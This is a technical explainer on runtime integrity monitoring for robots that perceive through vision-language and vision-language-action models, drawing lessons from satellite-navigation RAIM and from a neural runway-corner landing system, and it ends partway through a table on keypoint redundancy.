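# Runtime Integrity Monitors for Robots That Perceive Through Foundation Models

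## How robots use vision-language models, and how their perception fails

A runtime integrity monitor checks whether a robot's perception is still trustworthy while the robot is working, and triggers a safer behaviour when it is not. Integrity monitoring is most mature in satellite navigation, where integrity means the assurance that users will be warned in time if the system becomes dangerously wrong. A receiver provides this assurance by computing a bound on its position error (the protection level) and comparing it with the largest error the operation can tolerate (the alert limit).

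Many robots now recognise objects, judge scenes and choose movements with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of data and put to many uses. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text, and answers questions about a picture in words or labels. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Both can be wrong while their output looks normal, so robots that use them need runtime integrity monitors.

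### Where the model sits in the robot

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of foundation models by role into perception, reasoning and action.

A vision-language model used for perception takes camera images, sometimes with depth readings, and returns names, positions and descriptions, including for objects that no engineer listed in advance. A separate planner and controller then work from that output, and they may show no sign of a problem if a distance in it is wrong. Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, marked pairs of regions in 80 indoor and street scenes and asked a range of models how far apart they were, showing each pair from two to ten viewpoints. The true distance is the same from every viewpoint. Several models gave answers that were consistent across viewpoints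 but wrong, and a robot that treated agreement between viewpoints as a sign of accuracy would have accepted them. One general-purpose VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, gave the same distance in about 40% of its answers over the whole test set.

A model in the reasoning role plans by turning an instruction such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of skills the robot already has, like moving to a place or grabbing an object. In newer systems, a coding agent writes the whole program and revises it based on how it runs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in simulation in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. In one task, hanging up a tool, the program misjudged the ring of the wrench early on, but the error became apparent only at the end, when the arm missed. An agent that received only the outcome of each episode attributed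 the failure to the final reach and kept rewriting that step. Its success rate on new layouts was 7%. With a record of what each skill had returned, the agent could see the early error, and the success rate rose to 90%.

A VLA has no intermediate label or distance for anyone to inspect. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the scenes of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and observed how the arm moved. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing and told the arm to pick it up, the arm reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm moved in nearly the same way as it had with the original instruction.

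Altered scenes like these are examples of distribution shift, a difference between deployment conditions and those of training or calibration. A separate benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, varies the lighting, background, camera viewpoint and robot's starting position, among other things. It makes different changes from LIBERO-PRO, so a model that scores higher on LIBERO-Plus than another does on LIBERO-PRO isn't necessarily better. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that succeeded in 96.75% of standard runs and, without extra training, in 80.03% of 10,030 altered ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model succeeded in 98.2% of standard runs and 87.8% of altered ones. Camera viewpoints can easily change in ordinary use, such as when a bracket is knocked, and under viewpoint changes the *ΔWAM* model's success rate was only 60.9%, compared with about 76% for its best competitor.

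### Wrong distances, wrong names and dropped mugs

The type of failure matters greatly for monitoring. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of a prize-winning VLA doing simulated household chores. Failed grasps occurred in more tasks than any other fault. Errors in depth and localisation were also common. In some runs the robot confused its tasks, putting the chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

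Depth errors can be measured in metres, so an engineer can compare them with a tolerance. On Bhat and Yamasaki's test, the best general VLM was off by 6.22 metres on average, against 4.59 metres for ZoeDepth, a network built only to estimate depth. Long outdoor distances dominate those averages. On real indoor scenes, the best models came within about 0.6 metres, which would be enough to decide which room a chair is in but is far too imprecise for picking up a cup. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traces typical failed grasps to misalignments of less than a centimetre.

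Mistaking soup for salad dressing, or wet cement for pavement, is an error of meaning. A delivery robot could measure the position of the cement's surface to the millimetre and still drive into it. Such errors can't be measured on a scale as distances can, so there is no obvious counterpart to a tolerance in metres. Somebody has to decide which confusions are dangerous for a particular robot in a particular place.

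Some task failures may not involve perception errors. In the real-robot trials of *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), the more frequent of two typical failures was a poor grasp of an object that the system had correctly identified among the clutter. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) raised the mass of a simulated mug from 16.5 to 186.1 grams and showed it full of coffee. The VLA found the mug, gripped it and dropped it. A monitor that checks only object names and positions would correctly have raised no alarm in this case. However, the coffee was visible, so the drop could also be called a failure to infer weight from an image. A detector trained on successful and failed runs detects task failure, which is different from checking whether perception is correct, and good results at either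 task are little evidence of good results at the other.

### Why a confident answer is weak evidence

The simplest monitor would use the VLM's own confidence in its answer. This can be measured by the confidence level written in the model's output, or by the probability the model assigned internally to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. Either measure can be calibrated, discriminating, or both. It is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of answers with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Researchers usually score discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

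Above all, a monitor needs to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, and good calibration does not ensure that it can. In one comparison, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) included a dummy predictor that gave every run the average success rate of earlier runs. It had the lowest calibration error of the four methods, 0.017, but its AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

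*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small VLMs under distribution shift. Each model chose the dish in 100 photographs from four options, first with clean images and then with blur, glare, compression, darkness and other damage. Qwen2-VL-2B got 99% right on the clean images. In severe darkness it got 22%, no better than guessing, but its stated confidence still averaged 0.87. Under moderate damage, the model's internal probability was a much better signal of error than its stated confidence. In strong glare, where the model made about 13 errors, the internal probability had an AUROC of 0.91. In severe darkness the AUROC fell to 0.62, with an uncertainty range that includes chance.

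Ferdous also tried a standard fix, temperature scaling, which rescales confidence to match accuracy on a set of held-out examples. Fitting it on clean images reduced the calibration error on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002, but in severe darkness the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. The experiment covers two models of about two billion parameters and one kind of photograph, so it doesn't show whether larger models do better.

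Another weakness of a VLM's stated confidence is that it depends little on the reasoning that came before it, according to *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026). A VLM can write that it should recheck, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training for calibration sometimes made this worse. *VL-Calibration* (2026) examined 1,000 answers and found that the main source of confident mistakes was visual hallucination, in which the model reports things that are absent or misreads what is there.

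VLAs that output tokens assign probabilities to their actions, but these can be poor indicators of task failure even without a distribution shift. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested how well the action probabilities of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, separated failed from successful runs in 100 simulated test cases, and found an AUROC of 0.4485. Retraining the model on the outcomes of its own runs raised the AUROC to 0.7327, while average task success fell from 58% to 55%. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) offers a plausible explanation, which is that an action probability reflects the model's certainty about its next movement and does not directly measure whether the task will succeed. The model may therefore remain just as certain about its next movement after an irreversible failure.

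However, Huang and colleagues' confidence estimate, which draws on a VLA's internal activity, stayed informative on altered versions of LIBERO. They recalibrated it for each altered suite using labelled successes and failures from that suite, but a robot entering an unfamiliar building has no such labels. Their results suggest that, even with recalibration, a few overconfident failures remained when lighting or wording changed.

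### What a monitor can get wrong

A runtime monitor is a component that judges, during operation, whether another component is still trustworthy. In deployment it has no correct answers to compare with, a problem central to the survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021). Some monitors therefore learn from past failures, others estimate uncertainty, and others look for contradictions between sensors, between models or over time. Bhat and Yamasaki's steady but wrong distances suggest that looking for contradictions can miss errors, at least when every estimate comes from the same model. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback, a safer behaviour such as stopping, handing control to a simpler system or calling a human operator.

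A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a failure. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs or checks in which the monitor raises an alarm. The missed-detection rate is the share of failures for which it raises no alarm or raises one too late. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot makes 1,000 deliveries and its perception fails dangerously in 50. The monitor catches 45 of those failures in time but also interrupts 95 of the 950 sound deliveries. Both rates are 10%, but 95 of the 140 alarms, about two thirds, are false because sound deliveries are far more common than failures. An operator who sees that many false alarms may well start ignoring the alarms.

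The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per check or per run. At a rate of 1% per check, 63% of sound runs with 100 independent checks would contain at least one false alarm. The real figure is usually lower because successive camera images resemble each other, but the per-check rate alone is not enough to calculate it.

### Setting the alarm threshold from past runs

Most monitors reduce their evidence to a score, where higher means more suspicious, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction uses past examples to set that threshold so that it holds at a chosen rate on new examples of the same kind. Zollo and Zemel cite the 2023 method KnowNo as an early use in robotics. KnowNo decides when a robot's language-model planner should ask a person for help.

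To set the threshold, an engineer records 99 sound runs, notes the highest score in each, and takes the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. A new sound run then has at least a 90% probability of staying at or below the threshold.

This holds because, if nothing sets the new run apart from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It stays within the threshold whenever it takes one of the lowest 90, and ties can only raise the chance of that. By the same reasoning, for *n* calibration runs and a permitted rate of exceedance *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Much of the method's appeal is that this argument does not depend on how the neural network works or how its scores are distributed.

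It does depend on exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run could swap places without changing the statistics. Runs of an unchanged robot in one warehouse, with the same mix of jobs and lighting, may come close to meeting this condition. Calibrating by day and driving by night breaks it, and a software update between calibration and use may also break it. Ferdous's temperature scaling, though a different technique, illustrates the damage that can result from fitting on clean images and testing on images taken in the dark.

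Even where the condition holds, the 90% is an average over calibration sets and new runs. One set of 99 may give a threshold that holds for 86% of later runs, and another may give one that holds for 94%. Larger sets narrow this spread. The 90% is also not guaranteed for any particular scene. If nine runs in ten take place in bright rooms and one in ten in a dim corridor, a monitor that never gives a false alarm in the rooms but always gives one in the corridor meets the 90% exactly.

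The guarantee in the example also limits only false alarms, because all 99 calibration runs were sound. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy the same guarantee but miss about 90% of failures.

So a percentage quoted for a monitor is not enough to judge it by. Whether the machine is an aircraft, a car or a robot arm, the reader also needs to know exactly what is guaranteed and under what assumptions, how many false alarms the guarantee leads to per check, per episode or per hour, and what the robot does after an alarm. The robot's response matters because stopping is harmless for an arm over a table but may not be for a car in traffic.

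## Satellite navigation: how a receiver decides whether to trust its position

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites in known orbits and converts each travel time into a distance. Its cheap clock drifts, which adds the same unknown error to every distance. The receiver therefore needs at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*).

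With only four satellites, a receiver cannot check its position, because some combination of position and clock error will fit the four distances even if one satellite's clock is wrong. With five or more, it can test whether all the distances are consistent with a single position. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the extra satellites for this test. It is autonomous because the receiver doesn't wait for a warning from the ground. Satellite operators may take hours to remove a faulty satellite, and an aircraft close to the ground needs a warning within seconds.

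Aviation engineers have known of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) since the late 1980s, when satellites were scarce. Misra, Bayliss and colleagues (1990) found that neither GPS nor its Soviet counterpart GLONASS had enough spare measurements for a self-contained integrity check, but that the two together did. Aircraft have used RAIM since 1993 (EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup, *Milestone 2 Report*, 2015), and most air transport operations still depended on it in September 2026 (Berz, *Advanced RAIM*, Lima briefing, 2026). RAIM protects only horizontal navigation and typically assumes that no more than one satellite is faulty at a time. Its successor, advanced RAIM (ARAIM), combines constellations such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. Berz expected a horizontal version in about 2026 and one with vertical guidance in about 2030.

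### What one aircraft approach requires

The main target for vertical guidance is LPV-200, an approach in which satellite navigation guides the aircraft sideways and vertically down to 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the touchdown point. Existing LPV-200 approaches rely on extra ground stations and correction signals, which advanced RAIM would make unnecessary. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* gives these requirements, which come from international aviation standards:

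| Requirement | Figure for LPV-200 |
|---|---|
| Alert limit, vertical | 35 m |
| Alert limit, horizontal | 40 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | at most 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity risk | at most 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Vertical accuracy | within 4 m, 95% of the time |

The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between a dangerous error and an effective warning. Integrity risk is the probability that the error is beyond the alert limit and the crew gets no warning in time. A 50-metre error with a warning after three seconds doesn't count towards this risk.

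The limits depend on the operation. For a mid-size car on a freeway, Saleh and colleagues cite a sideways alert limit of 0.72 metres and a permitted rate of one failure per 100 million hours.

A receiver in flight cannot measure its true position error, so it compares its protection level with the alert limit instead. The protection level is a bound on the error that must hold with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected. Availability is the share of time in which the protection level is within the alert limit. The Technical Subgroup's simulations used an availability target of 99.5%.

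Continuity is the probability that an approach, once begun, finishes without an alarm or a loss of service. Without a continuity requirement, a designer could reach almost any level of integrity by making the alarm more sensitive. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) warns that the resulting interruptions could make a system impractical or even unsafe. After an alarm on approach, a crew can usually climb away and try again or use another navigation aid, but either option adds workload close to the ground.

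### Checking whether five sensors agree

The method is easier to follow in one dimension. Suppose five sensors measure the same distance, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The least-squares estimate is the value that minimises the sum of its squared differences from the measurements, which here is their average. Because independent errors partly cancel, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.447 metres.

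Each sensor's residual is its reading minus the average. The square root of the sum of the five squared residuals, called the length of the residual, measures the overall disagreement. If all five sensors are sound, the sum of squares follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends only on the number of spare measurements. Four of the five readings are spare here, because one is enough to find the one unknown. The true distance does not affect this distribution, so the receiver can use the test without knowing where it is.

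With four spare measurements and fault-free sensors, the sum of squares exceeds 28.5 in 1 of 100,000 checks, so an alarm threshold of √28.5, or about 5.34, on the length of the residual gives that false-alarm rate. Over a 150-second approach with one check per second, the probability of a false alarm would be about 0.15% if the checks were independent. But satellite errors change slowly, so the Technical Subgroup's *Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) treats the continuity allowance for 15 seconds as adequate for 150 seconds.

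Suppose one sensor reads 10 metres too far, and ignore noise for now. The average rises by 2 metres. The faulty sensor has a residual of 8 metres and the others −2 metres each, so the length is √(64 + 4 × 4) = 8.94 metres. The average therefore shifts by 2/8.94, or 0.224 metres, for each metre of residual length. This ratio is the same for a fault of any size. A 10-metre fault would normally raise the alarm, but a 5-metre fault produces a length of only 4.47 metres and would usually pass.

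The ratio of position error to residual differs between satellites and changes as they move. A measurement error from a satellite alone in its part of the sky can cause a large position error while leaving little residual. A receiver using this method has to allow for the satellite with the largest ratio.

### The worst fault that escapes the alarm

The test misses small faults, but these do little harm, and it almost always detects very large ones. The protection level has to cover the faults in between, which are large enough to matter but can go undetected because of noise.

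Suppose the designer accepts a missed-detection rate of 1 in 1,000. Noise reduces the visible effect of a fault by more than 3.09 standard deviations in only 1 of 1,000 checks. The largest fault that could escape detection at that rate would therefore produce a length of 5.34 + 3.09 = 8.43 without noise. This corresponds to an error of about 9.4 metres in one sensor and shifts the average by 0.224 × 8.43 = 1.88 metres.

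Ordinary noise may push the average further in the same direction. For a tail of 1 in 10 million, a normal distribution requires an allowance of 5.20 standard deviations, which is 5.20 × 0.447 = 2.33 metres. Adding the two parts gives

protection level = 1.88 + 2.33 = 4.21 metres.

The system is available with an alert limit of 5 metres, and the robot or aircraft may use the average as long as the residual stays below 5.34. It is unavailable with an alert limit of 4 metres, even if all five readings agree to the millimetre, because their agreement on one occasion doesn't change how large an undetected fault could be. A sixth sensor of the same quality would lower the protection level to about 3.7 metres and make the system available at the 4-metre limit.

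This calculation depends on the number of sensors, their noise and the chosen error rates, but not on the readings. For satellites, it also depends on their directions, which can be computed from their orbits, so airline dispatchers can predict some RAIM outages before departure.

The recipe is very cautious. For the average to be off by more than 4.21 metres without an alarm, noise would have to hide the fault and push the average further in the wrong direction. Even if one sensor is certain to be faulty, the probability of both happening is roughly 1 in 10 billion, whatever the size of the fault. Advanced RAIM gets smaller protection levels from the same sensors partly by removing this excess caution.

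### An error that all five sensors share

Suppose that every sensor reads 10 metres too far. Each reading rises by 10 metres, and so does the average. The residual of a sensor is its reading minus the average, so the two increases cancel:

(reading + 10) − (average + 10) = reading − average.

All five residuals stay the same. The chi-square test gives the same result and the protection level is still 4.21 metres, but the error in the average has shifted by 10 metres. A shared error of a kilometre would cancel in the same way. A more sensitive threshold would not help, because the shared error does not change the residuals.

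Partial sharing is also harmful. If *m* of the five sensors have the same error, the average shifts by √(*m*/(5(5 − *m*))) metres per unit of residual. Using that ratio in the earlier calculation gives these protection levels:

| Sensors with the same error | Shift of the average per unit of residual | Protection level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 m | 4.2 m |
| 2 | 0.365 m | 5.4 m |
| 3 | 0.548 m | 6.9 m |
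| 4 | 0.894 m | 9.9 m |
| 5 | no limit | none exists |

If a designer plans for one faulty sensor when two can fail together, the system would report a position error bound of 4.2 metres instead of the correct 5.4, and would wrongly allow an operation with an alert limit of 5 metres.

An equal error in every distance measured to one constellation's satellites doesn't affect the receiver's position, because it looks like a clock error, which the receiver solves for anyway. Errors are dangerous when they differ between satellites in the same pattern that a real movement of the receiver would produce. *Advanced RAIM* writes the measurements as *y* = *Gx* + *n*, where *x* holds the position and clock error, *n* is the noise and the matrix *G* describes the directions of the satellites. If a fault adds *Gd* to the measurements, the result is *G*(*x* + *d*) + *n*, which is what a receiver at *x*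 + *d* would have measured without a fault.

One plausible cause of such faults is a wrong value for the Earth's orientation in space, which satellite operators use to convert orbits into positions relative to the ground. This error would rotate the broadcast orbits of a whole constellation together and shift every user's computed position. The *Milestone 2 Report* names it as a possible explanation for the failure of April 2014, when most GLONASS satellites were faulty at once. Learned models may likewise share errors because they share training data, which matters for self-driving cars with several perception networks.

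### Giving each possible fault its own test

The chi-square test combines all disagreement into one number. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* (Joerger, 2016) lists this test and solution separation as the two most widely implemented methods. Solution separation starts from a list of fault hypotheses, each an assumption about which measurements are wrong. For each hypothesis, the receiver computes a second position without the suspect measurements and compares it with the position computed from all the measurements.

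With five sensors and one possible fault at a time, there are five such hypotheses, each with its own average of the other four readings. If no sensor is faulty, the difference between the full average and an average of four has a standard deviation of √(1/4 − 1/5), or 0.22 metres. Dividing a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 equally among the five tests puts each threshold at 4.75 standard deviations, or 1.06 metres.

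To find the protection level, suppose sensor 3 is faulty and no test raises an alarm. A fault of any size in sensor 3 does not affect the average of the other sensors. The full average is within 1.06 metres of that average, because the test comparing them passed. The full average can therefore be off by 4 metres only if ordinary noise puts the average of the other sensors off by at least 2.94 metres. The probability of that is easy to compute and does not depend on the size of the fault, so there is no need to search for the worst size.

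Advanced RAIM multiplies this probability by the prior probability of the fault and adds up the results. Leaving out some refinements, the protection level PL is the solution of

2*Q*(PL/σ₀) + Σ *p*ₖ *Q*((PL − *T*ₖ)/σₖ) = permitted integrity risk.

*Q*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds *z* standard deviations in one direction. The first term covers the fault-free case, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full estimate. Each term of the sum covers one fault hypothesis, with its prior probability *p*ₖ, threshold *T*ₖ and the standard deviation σₖ of the estimate that leaves out the suspect measurements.

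If each of the five sensors has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of being faulty during the operation, and the permitted risk is 1 in 10 million, the protection level is about 2.5 metres. This is below an alert limit of 4 metres, so the same sensors would now be available. The improvement comes from knowing that faults are rare and from using all of the permitted risk.

If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the receiver can no longer ignore double faults. The probability that both sensors are faulty in any of the ten pairs is about 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the permitted risk. The receiver has to add ten hypotheses, each with three sensors left, and the protection level rises to about 3.3 metres. The computing load for satellite navigation grows similarly as the fault probability rises. For 20 satellites, the Technical Subgroup counted 20 subsets at a fault probability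 of 1 in 100,000, 180 at 1 in 10,000 and potentially more than 1,000 at 1 in 1,000.

Older RAIM could neglect simultaneous faults partly because its alert limits were wide, such as the 556 metres allowed for one common class of horizontal operation. Under the tight limits of LPV-200, moderate errors in several satellites can add up to a dangerous position error. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* concludes that no conventional RAIM method can reliably detect enough of these cases.

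Advanced RAIM also tests for a fault in an entire constellation by computing a position from the other constellations alone. This can expose a fault that is undetectable within one constellation, provided a second constellation is sound and has enough satellites in good positions. The reference algorithm document works through an example with five satellites from each of two constellations. It assigns a fault probability of 1 in 100,000 to each satellite and 1 in 10,000 to each constellation. The resulting vertical protection level is 18.3 metres, within the limit of 35, and the horizontal level is 13.45 metres, within the limit of 40.

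Most of the vertical figure comes from the possible loss of a constellation. For the more demanding of the two constellation hypotheses, 7.3 metres come from the alarm threshold, 2.9 from small constant biases that even healthy satellites may have, and 8.1 from noise in the position computed from the other five satellites.

### Removing a faulty source

After an alarm, the receiver can try to identify the faulty source, remove it and continue with the rest. This is called fault exclusion, and it needs more redundancy than detection does. *Advanced RAIM* gives the example of two sensors that read 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. They plainly disagree, but the readings don't show which is wrong. A receiver using one constellation needs at least five satellites to detect a fault and at least six to exclude it.

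The reference algorithm looks for a subset of satellites that passes all the separation tests, trying the subset with the smallest chi-square value first. It then computes a new protection level for the subset that passes. Each option for exclusion adds a chance of choosing a wrong subset, so the algorithm divides the permitted integrity risk among the options in advance.

In the five-sensor example, removing one sensor raises the protection level of the earlier chi-square recipe from 4.21 to 4.96 metres, just inside an alert limit of 5 metres. If the designer also divides the 1-in-10-million tail probability equally among six options (excluding no sensor or any one of the five), the level with four sensors rises to about 5.1 metres. This exceeds the limit, so the receiver would have to stop even though it had found a consistent set of sensors.

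Whether exclusion is worth this trade-off depends on how long the operation lasts. For 30 satellites in two constellations, the reference document estimates the probability that a fault begins within 15 seconds at about 2 in a million, which is within the continuity allowance for an approach. Over an hour of flight, the probability rises to about 5 in 10,000, which exceeds the allowance, so the receiver must be able to exclude a fault and carry on.

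The chi-square test is secondary in this algorithm. If it fails while every separation test passes, the cause is probably a fault that is not on the list of hypotheses. The receiver must then treat its protection level as invalid and may not attempt exclusion, because both depend on that list.

### Why credible uncertainty is not yet integrity

An estimator usually reports an uncertainty along with its estimate. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls such a report credible if the evidence and the model behind it justify its statistical claim. For five sound sensors, the statement that the average is within 0.88 metres of the truth 95% of the time is credible. It does not bound the error in the other 5% of cases, let alone in 1 case in 10 million. It also includes no alert limit, fault hypothesis or deadline for a warning.

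An accurate report of uncertainty does not make an estimate usable. If an estimator correctly gives its standard deviation as 30 metres, a pilot still can't use the estimate for LPV-200. An integrity system must also compare the uncertainty with the needs of the operation and withdraw the estimate in time if it doesn't meet them. Calibrated confidence in a vision-language model has the same limitation, since knowing that an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong does not make it safe to act on.

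The reverse case is harder to notice. Yan, Song and colleagues describe a system whose current error is small but whose reported uncertainty is too low, because its designers overlooked a dependence between sensors. Nothing dangerous has happened yet, but any protection level calculated from that uncertainty is unreliable. They also note that a single dangerous error without a warning doesn't prove that the integrity risk exceeds its limit, because the limit is not zero. Such an error does call for an investigation into whether an assumption was wrong.

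### The assumptions behind the numbers

A protection level is only as reliable as the model of error tails used to calculate it. The figure of 5.20 standard deviations for a probability of 1 in 10 million assumes a normal distribution, but real satellite errors have heavier tails. Engineers usually compensate by using a wider normal distribution that covers the real errors, which reduces availability. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) simulated worldwide use of GPS and Galileo with nominal errors based on measured data. Vertical protection levels from normal distributions rose above 60 metres because of Galileo's heavy tails. A method that followed the tails more closely kept them below 40 metres and met the 35-metre limit more than 92% of the time.

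Fault rates are harder to establish. In the five-sensor example, suppose the receiver assumes a rate of 1 in 100,000 per sensor and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The calculated risk from single faults alone would then be about 85 times the permitted total, and the residuals would not reveal the error on an ordinary day. *Advanced RAIM* argues that a constellation's service history is too short to prove such low rates, so its operator must also publish performance commitments and keep them. These must cover how soon the operator removes a fault as well as how often faults begin, because a rare fault that lasts for weeks is likely to be present at any given moment. A ground organisation can then send receivers updated error and fault parameters, which are fixed in the software in traditional RAIM. One proposed design sends these updates monthly.

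The assumed probability of a constellation-wide fault strongly affects availability. The Technical Subgroup simulated GPS and Galileo with one satellite missing from each and an assured range accuracy of 1 metre. With a fault probability of 1 in 10,000, LPV-200 met the 99.5% availability target over 81% of the area between 70° north and 70° south. With a probability of 1 in 100 million, it met the target over the whole area. The lower probability allows no more than about one hour of such faults in 10,000 years, which is too rare to confirm by observing the satellites.

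Finally, the errors of different sources must be largely independent, or the designer must know how they depend on each other. The method does not cover a fault that affects two constellations at once, which aviation considers unlikely enough to neglect. Weaker correlations in ordinary noise also matter. If the errors of the five sensors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is 0.77 metres instead of 0.447. Noise then exceeds its 2.33-metre allowance in about 1 case in 750, instead of the intended 1 in 10 million. The correlation also makes the sensors agree more closely than independent ones would, so the chi-square test raises fewer alarms even though their average is less accurate.

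## Runway landing: error bounds for a neural network that locates an aircraft

An aircraft on final approach can find its position with a camera. Software locates the runway corners in the image and uses their surveyed coordinates to calculate where the camera was. Such a system could support a landing where jamming or terrain blocks satellite signals.

Researchers at Stanford University and A³, an Airbus company in California, have built a system of this kind around a neural network and adapted RAIM to it, starting with the residual test in 2025 and adding the protection level in 2026. Each runway corner takes the place of a satellite in their calculations. Unlike satellite signals, which come from separate machines with separate clocks, the corner positions all come from one network and one image.

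### From an image to a position

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) locates the runway's four corners in a 224-by-224-pixel crop of the camera image that contains the whole runway. A standard image-recognition network condenses the crop into a coarse grid of features. One added layer turns the features into four heat maps, one for each corner, whose cells hold the probability that the corner lies there. The predicted corner is the average of the cell positions, weighted by those probabilities. Because this average can fall between cells, the prediction can be accurate to less than a pixel even though the grid is coarse.

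Another added layer outputs a standard deviation for the horizontal and vertical position of each corner. The training labels give the true corners but no standard deviations, so the network has to learn these from its own errors. In its standard form, the training penalty for a coordinate with error *e* and predicted standard deviation *σ* is

*e*²/(2*σ*²) + log *σ*.

When *σ* is small, a large error makes the first term very large. Increasing *σ* reduces that term but raises the second term on every image. Over many similar images, the penalty is lowest when *σ*² equals the average squared error, so training teaches the network to predict its typical error for that kind of image.

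A solver then finds the aircraft's pose, which consists of three position coordinates and three angles. It starts from a rough pose, calculates where the four surveyed corners would appear in the image, and adjusts the pose until these calculated positions are as close as possible to the corners the network predicted. It divides each difference by that corner's predicted standard deviation, so a blurred corner counts for less than a sharp one.

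Four corners give eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each. The pose has six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. For a flat rectangle seen in perspective, these two amount to a check that the outline has right angles and the correct ratio of length to width. If the network misplaces a corner, there is usually no pose from which a runway of the known shape would have the outline it reports.

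The monitor measures the disagreement with the same chi-square test as a satellite receiver, here with two spare measurements, and rejects the image if the residual is too large. (The pseudocode printed in the paper appears to have this decision reversed, but the accompanying text has it the right way round.)

### A runway end 184 metres out of place

Valentin and colleagues trained the network on 10,093 images from a public dataset of runway approaches and validated it on another 1,261. The mean error was 0.80, 0.65 or 0.50 pixels, depending on which of three standard networks they built on. Replacing the heat maps with a conventional output layer raised the errors to 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop.

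These are crop pixels, which can be coarser than camera pixels. If a runway was too large for the crop, the software halved the image's resolution until the runway fitted. The camera the team simulated in 2026 would show a 50-metre-wide runway as more than 360 pixels wide from 1 km away. The software would have to halve that image's resolution at least once, so an error of 0.80 crop pixels would be at least 1.6 camera pixels. The researchers also made each crop around the labelled runway, so their results assume that an earlier stage has already found the correct runway.

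Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on a failure of a type they call common. The network had put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They first computed the residual for every validation image from the network's ordinary predictions, and the distribution of residuals closely followed the theoretical chi-square curve. They then recomputed the residuals with the far end misplaced by 184 metres, and the two sets of residuals were clearly separated.

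This is good evidence that the test can catch a gross error of that type. However, the researchers tested only one size of artificially inserted fault and report no false-alarm or missed-detection rate. A protection level is determined by faults near the limit of what the test can detect.

The theory gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate. With two spare measurements, the probability that the sum of squares exceeds a value *x* is e^(−*x*/2). A threshold of 23.0 therefore gives one false alarm in 100,000 images, the rate the team assumed in 2026. A 150-second approach at 30 images a second has 4,500 checks. If the checks were independent, about 4% of fault-free approaches would include a false alarm, but the actual figure has to be measured on whole approaches.

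The estimate is also sensitive to calibration. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. Overconfidence of that size hardly shows on a calibration plot, but without the correction, the sum of squares would be 1.44 times too large on average. The false-alarm rate would rise 34-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000 per image, because false alarms come from the tail of the distribution. If the checks were independent, most approaches would then include at least one false alarm.

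### Why four corners can reveal a fault but not identify it

After an alarm, a satellite receiver may be able to exclude the faulty satellite and continue. A system that estimates an unknown pose from four runway corners cannot exclude a faulty corner in the same way. Removing one corner leaves six measurements for six unknowns, and three corners normally fit some pose exactly. All four possible sets of three therefore fit equally well, whichever corner is wrong. The monitor can detect that something is wrong with the image but cannot identify which corner to remove.

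The same count gives the number of corners or other known points (keypoints) that exclusion needs:

| Keypoints | Unknowns | Spare measurements | Spare after removing one keypoint | Response to one faulty keypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 (position and orientation) | 2 | 0 | detection only |
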